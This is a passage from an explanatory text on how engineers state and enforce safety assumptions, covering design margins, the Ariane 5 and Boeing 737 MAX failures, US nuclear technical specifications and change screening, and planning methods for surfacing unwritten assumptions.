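A margin restricts operation every day, even though the violation it covers may never happen. The vessel's controller could wait until the reading reached 86 °C and still keep the peak to 99 °C under the contract's assumptions. By acting at 80 °C, it gives up six degrees of operating range to gain three seconds of tolerance for a late pump.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how pumps fail. If worn pumps usually start a second or two late, the margin makes most of these failures harmless. If they usually don't start at all, the margin only postpones the accident by three seconds, and the owner would do better to buy a relief valve. Some violations have no mild form. For example, a margin sized for small errors in a neural network's weights won't help against a flipped exponent bit.

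Engineers can also count the same margin twice. With the pump at its 5-second limit, the vessel tolerates a sensor error of just under 10 °C. With a sensor error of 3 °C, it tolerates a pump delay of just under 8.5 seconds. If one team relies on the first limit to allow an error of 8 °C and another relies on the second to allow a delay of 8 seconds, the vessel can reach 104 °C. Engineers should therefore record the joint condition on sensor error and pump delay, e + 2d < 20, instead of a separate allowance for each. The condition also depends on the heating rate. At 3 °C per second, the permitted pump delay for a 3 °C sensor error falls from 8.5 seconds to about 5.7.

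Too much caution can rule out every workable design, as Damera and colleagues found with the warehouse robot. A monitor with a good fallback usually gives up less operating range than a margin, so it is better when a violation is easy to observe early. A margin is better when nobody can observe the violation in time and most violations are small.

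## Reuse outside the original assumptions: Ariane 5 and the Boeing 737 MAX

A component can lose its safety margin when engineers reuse it in a different system. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up because a number in its guidance software grew too large. The same software had worked on Ariane 4, where the number stayed well within its limit. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after a flight-control function repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing had made that function much more powerful during development but kept its earlier assumptions about how pilots would respond. In both projects, engineers had considered the failure in advance and relied on an assumption to conclude that it was harmless.

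### The loss of Ariane 5 Flight 501

Ariane 5 carried two identical inertial reference units, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement and reported them to its main computer. One was active, and the other stood by in case the first failed. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains that the units' software was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

Part of that software aligns the unit before launch by finding the directions of gravity and north, assuming that the rocket is standing still. On Ariane 4 the alignment continued for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode. This let the launch team restart the countdown after a late hold without a new alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets' software would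 stay the same. The alignment therefore ran until about 40 seconds after lift-off, although its results are meaningless once the rocket is moving.

One of those results, the horizontal bias, depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted the bias from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which can only hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the bias exceeded the upper limit. The conversion failed, and the active unit shut down, as its specification required. The standby unit had failed in the same way a twentieth of a second earlier, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to.

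The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart. The alignment function would have switched off about ten seconds later.

The engineers had analyzed every conversion for this type of error, found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they wanted to use no more than 80% of the processor's capacity and believed that each was either physically limited or had a large margin. Ariane 4's trajectory did keep the horizontal bias in range. But the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this, and the project partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

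Let b(t) be the horizontal bias at time t. The unit's unwritten contract was roughly this:

A: −32,768 ≤ b(t) ≤ 32,767 for as long as the alignment runs

G: the unit reports the rocket's orientation and velocity correctly

Flying on Ariane 4 discharged A. For Ariane 5 nobody tried to discharge it, and it was false.

The shutdown rule depended on a different assumption, that an error in one unit leaves the other working. Ariane's engineers had designed mainly for random hardware faults, which rarely affect two units at once, so it made sense to stop a faulty unit and switch to the other. But a design error affects both units. The Board recommended that such units keep sending their best estimate instead of stopping, and that no function run in flight unless the flight needs it.

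The supplier could have exposed the fault on the ground by feeding a unit artificial acceleration signals for Ariane 5's predicted flight while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. Nobody ran this test, mainly because the specification didn't include the trajectory. In later simulations of the whole flight, engineers replaced both units with software models. They had originally planned to include the real electronics but decided against it in 1992, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. Like the idealized stand-ins in the warehouse-robot tests, the models lacked the real units' hidden limit, so they couldn't reveal the fault. After the accident, investigators ran the real software with the real trajectory and reproduced the failure.

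### Would a written precondition have saved the rocket?

Bertrand Meyer, who had popularized contracts in programming, saw the accident as a case for them. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called it a "reuse specification error". The requirement that the horizontal bias fit in 16 bits appeared in an obscure part of a document and nowhere in the code. They proposed that the conversion routine start with an explicit precondition:

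horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias

Engineers could have turned on an automatic check of this line during testing. More importantly, reviewers would have checked whether every use of the routine satisfied it, and found that Ariane 5's did not. Jézéquel and Meyer answered "probably yes" to the question of whether this would have prevented the crash.

Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, doubted that a precondition would have prevented the Ariane 5 failure. Garlington, who had worked on flight-control software for several US combat aircraft, argued that too many things had to go right. Engineers who thought an overflow practically impossible might not have written the precondition, or might have written it incorrectly, as Jézéquel and Meyer had. Their routine takes an integer as its input, but the actual error happened while the software was producing that integer, so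 the check would have come too late. Their precondition also has no lower limit, so it accepts a large negative number that would cause the same failure.

A correct precondition might not have helped either. Reviewers at the supplier didn't have Ariane 5's trajectory and might not have known enough about the rocket as a whole. A test that didn't use that trajectory would not have violated the precondition. Jézéquel and Meyer themselves expected the project to turn off the check in flight to save processing time. Garlington pointed out that a proper test of the integrated system would have found the fault even without a contract.

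Others thought the argument about programming methods was beside the point. Robert Dewar, an advocate of Ada, the language of the unit's conversion code, remarked that almost any extra care in this area would have avoided the crash. *The Ariane Flight Failure* attributes the loss to faults in how the project captured the rocket's requirements and sized its onboard computing system, not to software errors. Jézéquel published Dewar's comment with a reply to Garlington, in which he conceded that contracts were neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. He wrote that it was necessary to check a component's specification before reusing the component in a new context.

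Garlington's objections are persuasive when people only read or test a precondition, but weaker when someone has to prove it. Under the obligation reading of a contract, whoever assembles the rocket must prove that its trajectory keeps the horizontal bias in range. That proof can't succeed without the trajectory, so it would have become obvious that the specification left the trajectory out. The precondition also doesn't have to depend on an engineer's judgment of what is likely, because a modern program verifier automatically generates a range condition for every such conversion.

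Someone could still have made the proof succeed by assuming that the horizontal bias has a large margin, which is roughly what the partners had agreed, but that assumption would then have been on a list that the Ariane 5 team could check. The Board recommended identifying every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it receives, and it thought that every mission-critical device should come with a declaration of its limits. Car-industry rules now require something similar for components designed before anyone knows which vehicle will use them.

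### How MCAS gained power

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. In some conditions they tend to push the nose up when the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is already high. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold. Pilots could stop it with the trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabilizer, but it activated again if the measured angle was still high five seconds later.

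KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes how Boeing expanded MCAS. In 2012 MCAS could turn the stabilizer by at most 0.6° at a time. Boeing tested mistaken movements of this size in a simulator and classified the hazard as "major", meaning that it could significantly reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload but would still leave the aircraft able to land. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to improve handling near a stall at lower speeds. The limit rose to 2.5° at low speeds and stayed at about 0.65° at high speeds.

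The new MCAS did not refine the old one, because it weakened the guarantee on how far a faulty activation could turn the stabilizer from at most 0.6° to at most 2.5°. Boeing therefore had to recheck anything that relied on the smaller limit. The change also made the pilots' reaction time matter more. According to KNKT, MCAS turned the stabilizer by 0.81° in three seconds. At that rate, the old version would have stopped at its limit after 2.2 seconds, so a pilot who reacted after ten seconds would have faced no larger movement than one who reacted after three. The new version needed more than nine seconds to reach its limit, and until then each second of delay added another 0.27°.

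Boeing reassessed the hazard in 2016 but kept the "major" classification, reasoning that the high-speed case was the most dangerous and had hardly changed. KNKT gives two conflicting accounts of the low-speed case. In one, Boeing evaluated a full 2.5° movement in the simulator and rated it "minor". In the other, the simulations went only as far as 0.6°. Either way, the reassessment relied on the original assumptions about pilots. Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated faulty activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to undo each movement before the next.

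Because the hazard was classified as only "major", Boeing did not have to do the detailed failure analyses that more serious hazards require, or to give MCAS a second source of data. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

Using a single sensor was acceptable only if pilots could be relied on to cope when it failed. Boeing's records show 25 false activations of the 737's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, or about one in every ten million hours. Most came from faulty angle-of-attack readings. US guidance allows a catastrophic failure at most about once in a billion flight hours, so these faults were roughly a hundred times too frequent for a function that could destroy the aircraft.

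Regulators knew only part of this. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel convened by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function or kept the certification documents up to date as the design changed. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, published in 2020, criticized Boeing for not telling the FAA that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and had judged the result catastrophic.

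### What the pilots did

The assumptions themselves were standard. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, lists four that Boeing applied to flight controls on all its aircraft:

- Pilots will readily recognize an unwanted movement and can counter it by using the controls in the normal way.
- Doing so will not take exceptional skill or strength.
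- Pilots will act immediately to reduce the force on the controls, for example by using the trim switches.
- Pilots will follow the emergency procedures they have memorized.

Boeing also followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds.

Boeing's simulator tests could not show whether these assumptions would hold in a real failure. The testers moved the stabilizer directly, without simulating the false sensor reading that would cause MCAS to move it. In a real aircraft, that reading also sets off the stick shaker and makes the captain's airspeed and altitude disagree with the first officer's. The pilots on the accident flights therefore had to diagnose several problems at once, rather than the single problem presented in the simulator.

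The captain's angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20° too high. A repair company had miscalibrated it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). When MCAS first activated, the captain pulled back on the control column in less than two seconds, within the assumed three. But MCAS turned the stabilizer for ten seconds before the captain used the trim switches, and on the second activation the captain used them after eight seconds. MCAS activated more than 20 times in one six-minute period. The crew countered it each time, but not fully toward the end. By then the first officer was pulling with a force of 103 pounds. The certification rules allow at most 75 pounds for a brief two-handed pull.

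So the pilots responded with the control column within the assumed time, but they did not trim as assumed. KNKT notes that they were reacting to the force on the column and not to MCAS, which nobody had told them about.

A different crew had landed the same aircraft safely on its previous flight, despite the same fault. They took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, then used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim, which also disabled MCAS. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped by warning them that the aircraft was diving, so their success is weak evidence of how an ordinary crew of two would do.

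That crew received no alert that the aircraft's two sensors disagreed. The certified design included such an alert on every 737 MAX, but a subcontractor's software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen. KNKT concluded that if the alert had appeared, the crew would most likely have reported it, and that the mechanics' instructions would then have led them to check the sensor.

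In November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual to describe the effects of a false sensor reading and tell pilots to set the cutout switches to cutout and leave them there. These instructions were not enough to make the assumption true when the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 faced the same kind of fault four months later. Flight data suggest that the crew did use the switches, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. The data also suggest that they reconnected the electric trim about half a minute before the crash. MCAS then activated again, and the aircraft pitched down.

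### An assumption about numbers and an assumption about people

For Ariane 5, one calculation could have shown whether the planned trajectory kept the horizontal bias below 32,768 for the first 40 seconds, and repeating it would have given the same answer. For the 737 MAX, the corresponding assumption was that the crew would return the aircraft to trim after every unwanted MCAS movement. Only some crews will do this, and the proportion depends on their training, what they know about the aircraft and what else is happening in the cockpit.

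| | Ariane 5 | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The horizontal bias fits in 16 bits while the alignment runs | The crew undoes every unwanted MCAS movement in time |
| What changed | A faster trajectory | A larger movement at low speeds |
| What a contract could have exposed | The new trajectory violates the assumption | The new limit reopens the old assessment, and no component guarantees the crew's response |
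| Evidence needed | A calculation or one realistic simulation | Trials with many ordinary crews and all the alerts |

A formal contract could have helped with the 737 MAX even though the aircraft's safety depended partly on its crew. It would have shown that MCAS needed either an accurate sensor reading or a correct response from the crew, and that neither was guaranteed. A refinement check would also have flagged the higher limit. An engineer could have computed, as a quotient, exactly what the crew would have to do to keep the aircraft safe. But while a supplier can build a component to meet a contract, pilots can only be trained, and nobody can prove that their training will work under stress.

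Only large experiments could have supplied the rest. If faulty readings occur once in ten million flight hours and a crash may occur at most once in a billion hours, no more than about 1 crew in 100 may fail to cope. To show this with 95% confidence, Boeing would have had to test about 300 crews without a failure. The crews would have to be ordinary airline crews who didn't know what was coming, since a test pilot who expects a fault will probably recognize it sooner. But even a small trial could have refuted the assumption, and the test pilot's delay of more than ten seconds in 2012 was already evidence against it.

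Because such trials are expensive, removing the assumption is usually better than proving it. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares the readings from both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can't move the stabilizer farther than the pilots can counter with the column alone. The new design still relies on pilots, but much less than before. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

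### Changes to US certification

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure when they assume that pilots will respond promptly and correctly, on both existing and new aircraft. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for testing such assumptions and to make those methods part of certification. In 2002 a joint study by the FAA and the industry had already found that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make an error with a particular design.

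In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act directed the FAA to write rules requiring manufacturers to use realistic pilot response times when they assess significant design changes, to update the assessment after each further significant change, and to give FAA staff the data and assumptions behind it. These requirements address most of what went wrong with the assessment of MCAS.

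The FAA issued a revised rule on system safety assessments for large aircraft in August 2024, and it took effect the following month. The rule makes the criteria more consistent across an aircraft's systems, including its flight controls. It doesn't set a reaction time for pilots, which is probably sensible, because the Lion Air captain met the three-second assumption and the aircraft still crashed. Without one, a manufacturer still has to justify its assumptions about pilots separately for each failure, and the FAA has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

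## How nuclear plants enforce the assumptions of their safety analysis

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes plants keep checking their safety assumptions for as long as they run, whereas US aviation rules mostly govern what a manufacturer assumes while designing an aircraft. Before a plant can operate, its owner calculates what would happen in a list of accidents, such as a burst cooling pipe, and shows that enough of the barriers around the radioactive material would hold. Each calculation assumes certain starting conditions and that certain equipment works. The plant's *technical specifications* make these assumptions conditions of its license, so a plant that stops meeting one has to correct the problem by a deadline or shut down.

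### From the analysis to the control room

The federal rule *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* (10 CFR 50.36, eCFR) requires the applicant to derive the specifications from its safety analysis report. The applicant must also summarize the reasons for them, but this summary, called the *bases*, does not become part of the specifications. In simple cases, the limit is the same number used in the analysis. If the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, the NRC sets that as the limit.

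The rule divides the specifications into six main parts, and the cooling vessel could have an entry in each.

*Safety limits* protect the barriers against a release of radioactive material by bounding variables such as pressure. If a reactor exceeds one, the licensee (the company that holds the license) must shut it down and may not restart it until the NRC agrees. The vessel's safety limit would be 100 °C.

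*Limiting safety system settings* are the values of a variable at which automatic protection acts. The licensee must choose each setting so that the protection has time to work before the variable reaches its safety limit. For the vessel, the setting is the 80 °C reading at which the controller starts the pump.

*Limiting conditions for operation* are the lowest levels of equipment performance that safe operation requires, such as a pump starting within 5 seconds. If the plant doesn't meet one, the licensee must shut down the reactor or take whatever remedial action the specifications allow.

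*Surveillance requirements* are the tests, calibrations and inspections that show whether the plant is still within its limits. For example, plant staff would have to time the pump and calibrate the sensor at fixed intervals.

*Design features* are materials and dimensions not covered by the earlier parts that would significantly affect safety if altered. The vessel's heating limit could be listed here as a maximum heater size.

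*Administrative controls* cover management, procedures, record keeping, audits and reporting.

A safety analysis report contains far too many statements for all of them to become license conditions. In the NRC's *Technical Specifications* (1995), a final rule, the agency therefore adopted criteria for choosing. A plant needs a limiting condition for anything that meets at least one of these four:

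1. It is an instrument that detects significant deterioration of the reactor coolant system's pressure boundary and shows it in the control room.
2. It is a variable, design feature or operating restriction that serves as a starting condition in the analysis of an accident that breaks or threatens a barrier against release.
3. It is equipment that such an analysis mainly relies on to limit the accident.
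4. Operating experience or a probabilistic risk assessment has shown that it matters significantly to public health and safety.

The second criterion covers assumptions about the plant's state before anything goes wrong. The second and third criteria both select things the existing accident analysis uses, while the fourth can add equipment that doesn't appear in that analysis. Plants licensed before August 18, 1995, don't have to revise their specifications to fit the criteria.

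Limits that meet none of the criteria can move to the safety analysis report, where they are easier to change. A member of the public complained that licensees could then alter them without a license amendment, and that objectors would lose their chance to intervene. The NRC (1994) replied by citing a 1993 policy statement that defined what the specifications must control.

### A worked entry: the accumulators

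The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* for Westinghouse plants is a template with sample values that each plant replaces with its own. One of its entries, LCO 3.5.1, covers the accumulators, which are tanks of borated water under nitrogen pressure. If a large pipe bursts and the reactor loses pressure, the nitrogen pushes the water into the core without any pump or signal. For a plant with four accumulators, the main part of the entry works like this:

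| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Assumption in the accident analysis | Three accumulators empty into the core, driven by nitrogen at the lowest permitted pressure |
| Limiting condition | All four accumulators work, with nitrogen between 385 and 481 pounds per square inch |
| Surveillance | Operators check each tank's pressure and water volume every 12 hours |
| Required action | Restore a faulty accumulator within 24 hours |
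| If that fails | Stop the nuclear reaction within 6 hours and bring coolant pressure down to 1,000 pounds per square inch within 12 |

The accompanying bases in the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2005) explain why the plant needs four tanks when the analysis counts only three. The analysis assumes that the fourth tank's water spills out through the broken pipe. Someone who read only the entry might think the fourth tank was a spare. The bases also give a separate reason for each pressure limit. The analysis uses the lower limit because higher pressure would keep the fuel cooler. The upper limit keeps the tank's relief valve from opening.

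The NRC explained in a letter to licensees that the specifications usually require every redundant part of a safety system to be working because the safety analysis has to allow for a single failure.

A limiting condition applies only in certain operating modes, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5* explains. The accumulator entry stops applying once the coolant pressure is low enough, so the last step in the table ends at that pressure.

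Even a plant that follows this entry perfectly can run for a while when the assumption is false. The standard specifications let operators extend a surveillance interval by a quarter, so if a tank lost pressure just after one check, the loss could go unnoticed for 15 hours. The repair can take another 24 hours and reducing the coolant pressure another 12, for a total of 51 hours. If large pipe breaks happen once in 100,000 years of operation, the chance of one in those 51 hours is about 6 in 100 million. The specifications allow short violations because an accident is very unlikely to happen during one.

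### Deadlines that depend on risk

Regulators can use the same kind of calculation to set the deadline. Earlier editions of the standard allowed one hour to restore an accumulator with low pressure. The NRC accepted 24 hours after a study found that the added risk was small.

Many plants now have permission to calculate some deadlines as they go, using a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often combinations of failures would damage the core. Let f₀ be the normal yearly frequency of core damage and f₁ the frequency with the faulty equipment out of service. The *risk-informed completion time*, in years, is then at most

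t = 10⁻⁵ / (f₁ − f₀)

A similar limit applies to large early releases of radioactivity, and the time allowed for repairs is capped at 30 days however small the risk. If a failed pump raises the frequency of core damage by one in a thousand per year, the plant has about 3.7 days to repair it. If a second component fails during the repair, the plant has to recalculate the deadline, which may become much shorter. A fixed deadline for each component can fail to account for the combined risk of simultaneous failures.

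The drawback is that the deadline now depends on another model. If the model understates the increase in risk by a factor of three, the plant gets 11 days instead of 3.7. Plants can also set their own surveillance intervals under a change called TSTF-425. The NRC's *Changes Related to LCO 3.5.8* (2015) lists this change as affecting all five sets of standard specifications.

### Screening changes to the plant

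A limit derived from an analysis is only as good as the match between the analysis and the plant, and plants change constantly. Under the eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, a licensee must get a license amendment before any change that alters the technical specifications. It also needs one if the change would do any of the following:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood of an equipment malfunction, or the consequences of either (four separate tests);
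- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result (two tests);
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier against release;
- depart from the method of evaluation used in the safety analysis.

The licensee does this screening itself. It must keep a written evaluation of each change it makes without an amendment, and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The rule covers procedures as well as equipment, including the operator actions and response times that the safety analysis report assumes.

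Boeing's expansion of MCAS should have failed a test like this, but the same engineers who underestimated the hazard would have done the screening. Unlike contract refinement, the nuclear rule allows minimal increases in risk. It compares each change with a safety report already updated for earlier changes, so small increases can in principle add up.

The last test protects the calculation method, which is in effect the plant's world model. Suppose the owner of the cooling vessel replaces the original calculation, which gave a peak of 93 °C, with a more exact one that gives 90 °C for the same equipment. The owner then installs a pump that takes a second longer to start, and the new calculation gives 92 °C. Comparing this with the old 93 °C suggests that the slower pump lowered the peak by 1 °C, when it actually raised it by 2 °C. In 1997, NRC staff took the position that the licensee must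 use the same valid method for the plant before and after the change, which rules out this comparison.

The NRC now wants to relax the screening through a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, dated July 1 according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The rule would make two changes to 50.59. First, licensees could use calculated risk figures to show that an increase in accident frequency or equipment malfunctions is minimal, if they also maintain safety margins and layers of protection. Second, they could change an evaluation method without a separate review if they have an NRC-approved program for testing that method and measuring its uncertainty. The NRC would then examine how a licensee decides that a model is credible, and would no longer have to examine each new model.

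The agency argues that the present rule discourages licensees from adopting more accurate tools, and it is probably right that some plants still use outdated methods for this reason. But licensees gain more from a model that shows spare margin than from one that shows a shortage, so outside review matters most for the changes they most want to make. The effect of changing the rule will depend heavily on how strict the approved programs turn out to be.

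Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) gave December 2026 as the expected date for the final rule. A separate proposal from September would cut routine reporting and record keeping (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). In October, gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) reported that the first major reactor rule the NRC completed under the same executive order covered the use of government test data.

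### Late checks and weak limits

When a plant misses a surveillance, nobody has confirmed that the equipment still works, but the standard specifications don't force an immediate shutdown. The licensee has 24 hours or one full surveillance interval from discovery, whichever is longer, to do the test, and must assess the risk of any delay beyond 24 hours. This is reasonable because most equipment passes its tests, although the argument is weaker for equipment that nobody has ever tested properly.

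A plant can also test on time but with an inaccurate method. Some plants' specifications, for example, did not cite the laboratory standard that the NRC considered accurate for monitoring how the charcoal in air-cleaning filters degrades. The NRC asked those plants, in its *Generic letters* notice, to adopt the standard or propose an alternative. Until they did, a filter could pass its surveillance test while removing less radioactive material than the accident analysis assumed.

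The most serious failure is a license limit that doesn't protect the safety analysis, because operators can obey it and still violate the analysis's assumptions. The NRC's *Dispositioning of Technical Specifications That Are Insufficient to Assure Plant Safety* (Administrative Letter 98-10, 1998) describes two such cases without naming the plants.

In the first case, a licensee reviewed its cooling-water system and found that its specifications might set too low a minimum level for the ultimate heat sink, the body of water that carries away the plant's heat. At that level, some emergency equipment might not get enough cooling water during certain accidents. The licensee told its operators to maintain a higher level and drafted a license amendment, but put the amendment off while it prepared for an outage. It never reported the problem, and the NRC discovered it about a year after the instruction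 to operators took effect.

In the second case, a new fuel design and earlier changes to a system that blocks control-rod movements had made a fuel limit too weak. If someone withdrew a control rod by mistake, the limit might no longer prevent fuel damage. Again the licensee introduced internal controls but did nothing more until the NRC asked questions.

Both plants were probably safe enough in the meantime if their operators followed the stricter instructions. But an internal instruction lacks the legal force of a license condition, and a later manager who didn't know the reason for it might have dropped it. The NRC accepts such instructions as a short-term fix and expects a license amendment to follow promptly. In Regulatory Guide 1.239 (2020), it endorsed an industry procedure for these cases. The 1998 letter doesn't include a count of the weak limits licensees had found, so it isn't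 evidence of how common they were.

### Assumptions without a gauge

The accumulator entry works because operators can read the pressure from a gauge, a particular crew has to read it, and that crew has a fixed time to act. The company also violates its license if it keeps running the plant after the deadline. Responsibility is clear even for exceptions. In 1983, when the NRC allowed plants to depart from their licenses in emergencies, it stated that any licensed senior operator for the unit could make the decision, which would pass to more senior staff if they were available. The NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* recounts this history.

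Many assumptions can't be checked this way. A plant can train its operators and time them in a simulator, but it can't check every 12 hours how they would respond to a real accident. It also can't measure whether redundant pumps share a hidden design fault, as the two guidance units on Ariane 5 did. Testing each pump separately won't reveal a fault that appears only in accident conditions.

Assumptions about natural hazards are even harder to enforce. The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan was prepared for a tsunami of about 6 meters, but the one that struck in 2011 was about 14 meters. Operators could have inspected the seawall every day without learning that the assumed wave was too small. The criteria for technical specifications have the same limitation, because the second criterion covers a starting condition only if someone has already analyzed the corresponding accident.

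## Methods for finding assumptions nobody wrote down

Operators can monitor an assumption only after someone has identified it, and formal tools can't find assumptions about things the model leaves out. For example, the model of the cooling vessel doesn't include the coolant tank, so even if a solver dropped every assumption on the list, its results wouldn't show that the pump could start on time while the tank is empty.

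A maintenance worker might think of that within a minute. Military planners, intelligence analysts and safety engineers have developed procedures for getting this kind of knowledge out of people. An assumption can go unmentioned because someone who doubts it keeps quiet, or because nobody has ever thought about it. A procedure that gets people to voice their doubts may do little to uncover assumptions nobody has considered.

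### Working backward from a plan

RAND, a US research organization, developed Assumption-Based Planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when extrapolating from trends had become unreliable. Planners start with an existing plan and, if possible, interview the people who wrote it. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, divide the work into five steps:

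1. List the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force significant changes to the plan.
2. Choose a time horizon, and mark an assumption as *vulnerable* if some plausible event within that time would make it false.
3. Define *signposts*, which are events or thresholds that clearly show that an assumption's vulnerability is changing.
4. Define *shaping actions*, which help to prevent the assumption from failing, or to bring the failure about if it would be welcome.
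5. Define *hedging actions*, which prepare the organization for the failure. Planners find these by imagining a world in which the assumption has already failed and planning again for that world.

For the assumption that the coolant tank is full, a run of late deliveries might be a signpost, signing up a second supplier would be a shaping action, and installing a relief valve that needs no coolant would be a hedging action. James Dewar's 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls the most important assumptions "load-bearing", a term that means nearly the same for a plan as for a proof.

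The first step, finding the assumptions, is hard because planners rarely write down the most important ones. The RAND team looked for statements that reflect a choice. "We will stress offensive operations" is one, since an army could sensibly choose otherwise, and a reader can ask what must be true for the choice to be right. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" doesn't help, because no army would aim for the opposite. The team also looked for things a plan relied on with no discussion of what to do if they failed. An engineer can read a design the same way. The designer of the cooling plant chose a single temperature sensor, which makes sense only if the sensor never freezes.

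Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions in a draft of the Army's future doctrine, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Looking back at the sample they published, they judged that only the implicit ones were arguably important. One was that American long-range weapons would be militarily effective. Some implicit assumptions go unrecognized, while others are politically awkward, such as the draft's assumption that the United States would still have a separate army in 15 years, which few army planners would want to question in writing.

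To find vulnerable assumptions, the team had to stop experts from projecting the present forward, so they asked 16 people to imagine waking after 30 years of sleep. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before saying what the Army should now do. The questions showed what the experts thought might change. One question was whether projectile weapons still dominated the battlefield, which bears directly on the assumption about long-range weapons. Fourteen people finished all three rounds, and the team chose four pairs of assumptions and possible changes to study further. All the participants worked at RAND, although almost half were serving officers on assignment there, so they may have shared blind spots.

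Dewar and colleagues' best example of a signpost comes from the oil company Shell. In the 1980s Shell was considering an expensive platform in a North Atlantic gas field, which would pay off only if gas prices stayed high. Prices could collapse if European countries dropped an informal agreement to buy no more than 35% of their oil and gas from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners reasoned that ending the agreement would require political reform in Moscow, so they identified people who might lead it, including Mikhail Gorbachev, and watched their careers.

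### Challenging a conclusion

US intelligence analysts use a shorter procedure, the *key assumptions check*, which starts from a judgment instead of a plan. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* lists it as one of the *structured analytic techniques*, step-by-step methods meant to expose an analyst's reasoning and reduce bias. The analysts write down their main judgment and list everything, stated or not, that must be true for it to hold. They ask why each item must be true and what could make it false, and keep only the items that are necessary for the judgment.

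Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016), describe a CIA paper that rests largely on such a check. Its writers found four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment. For each, they set out the evidence on both sides, the gaps in that evidence and the consequences if the assumption was mistaken. They also looked for signs that the assumption had once been true but no longer was, which is worth doing for safety proofs too.

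Richard Mason and Ian Mitroff's *strategic assumption surfacing and testing*, described in *Challenging Strategic Planning Assumptions* (1981), relies on disagreement instead. An organizer puts people who think alike in the same group, so that the groups disagree with each other. Each group takes a different strategy, lists everyone whose behavior could affect it, and works out what it has to assume about each of them for the strategy to succeed. It then rates each assumption for importance and certainty. The groups debate the assumptions that are important but uncertain, and finish with a list they can all accept and a list of research questions where they still disagree. At the cooling plant, one group might defend the pump and another the relief valve, which would give the valve group a good reason to ask who refills the coolant tank.

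Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan tested this approach in a 1986 laboratory experiment. Groups that debated opposing assumptions produced better assumptions than groups that sought consensus or used a devil's advocate. But people in the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to work together again, so staff who can choose the method will probably choose consensus.

### Whether the techniques improve analysis

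Evidence from working analysts is thinner. Artner and colleagues examined 63 intelligence papers, most of them from 2013 and 2014, and found that 18 used structured techniques to some extent. Those 18 covered a wider range of outcomes than the rest. In one of the other papers, the reviewers found a crucial but debatable assumption that an assumptions check could have tested. But analysts had chosen when to use the techniques, so the papers may have differed for other reasons. The reviewers also judged the quality of the papers' arguments and didn't check whether the forecasts came true.

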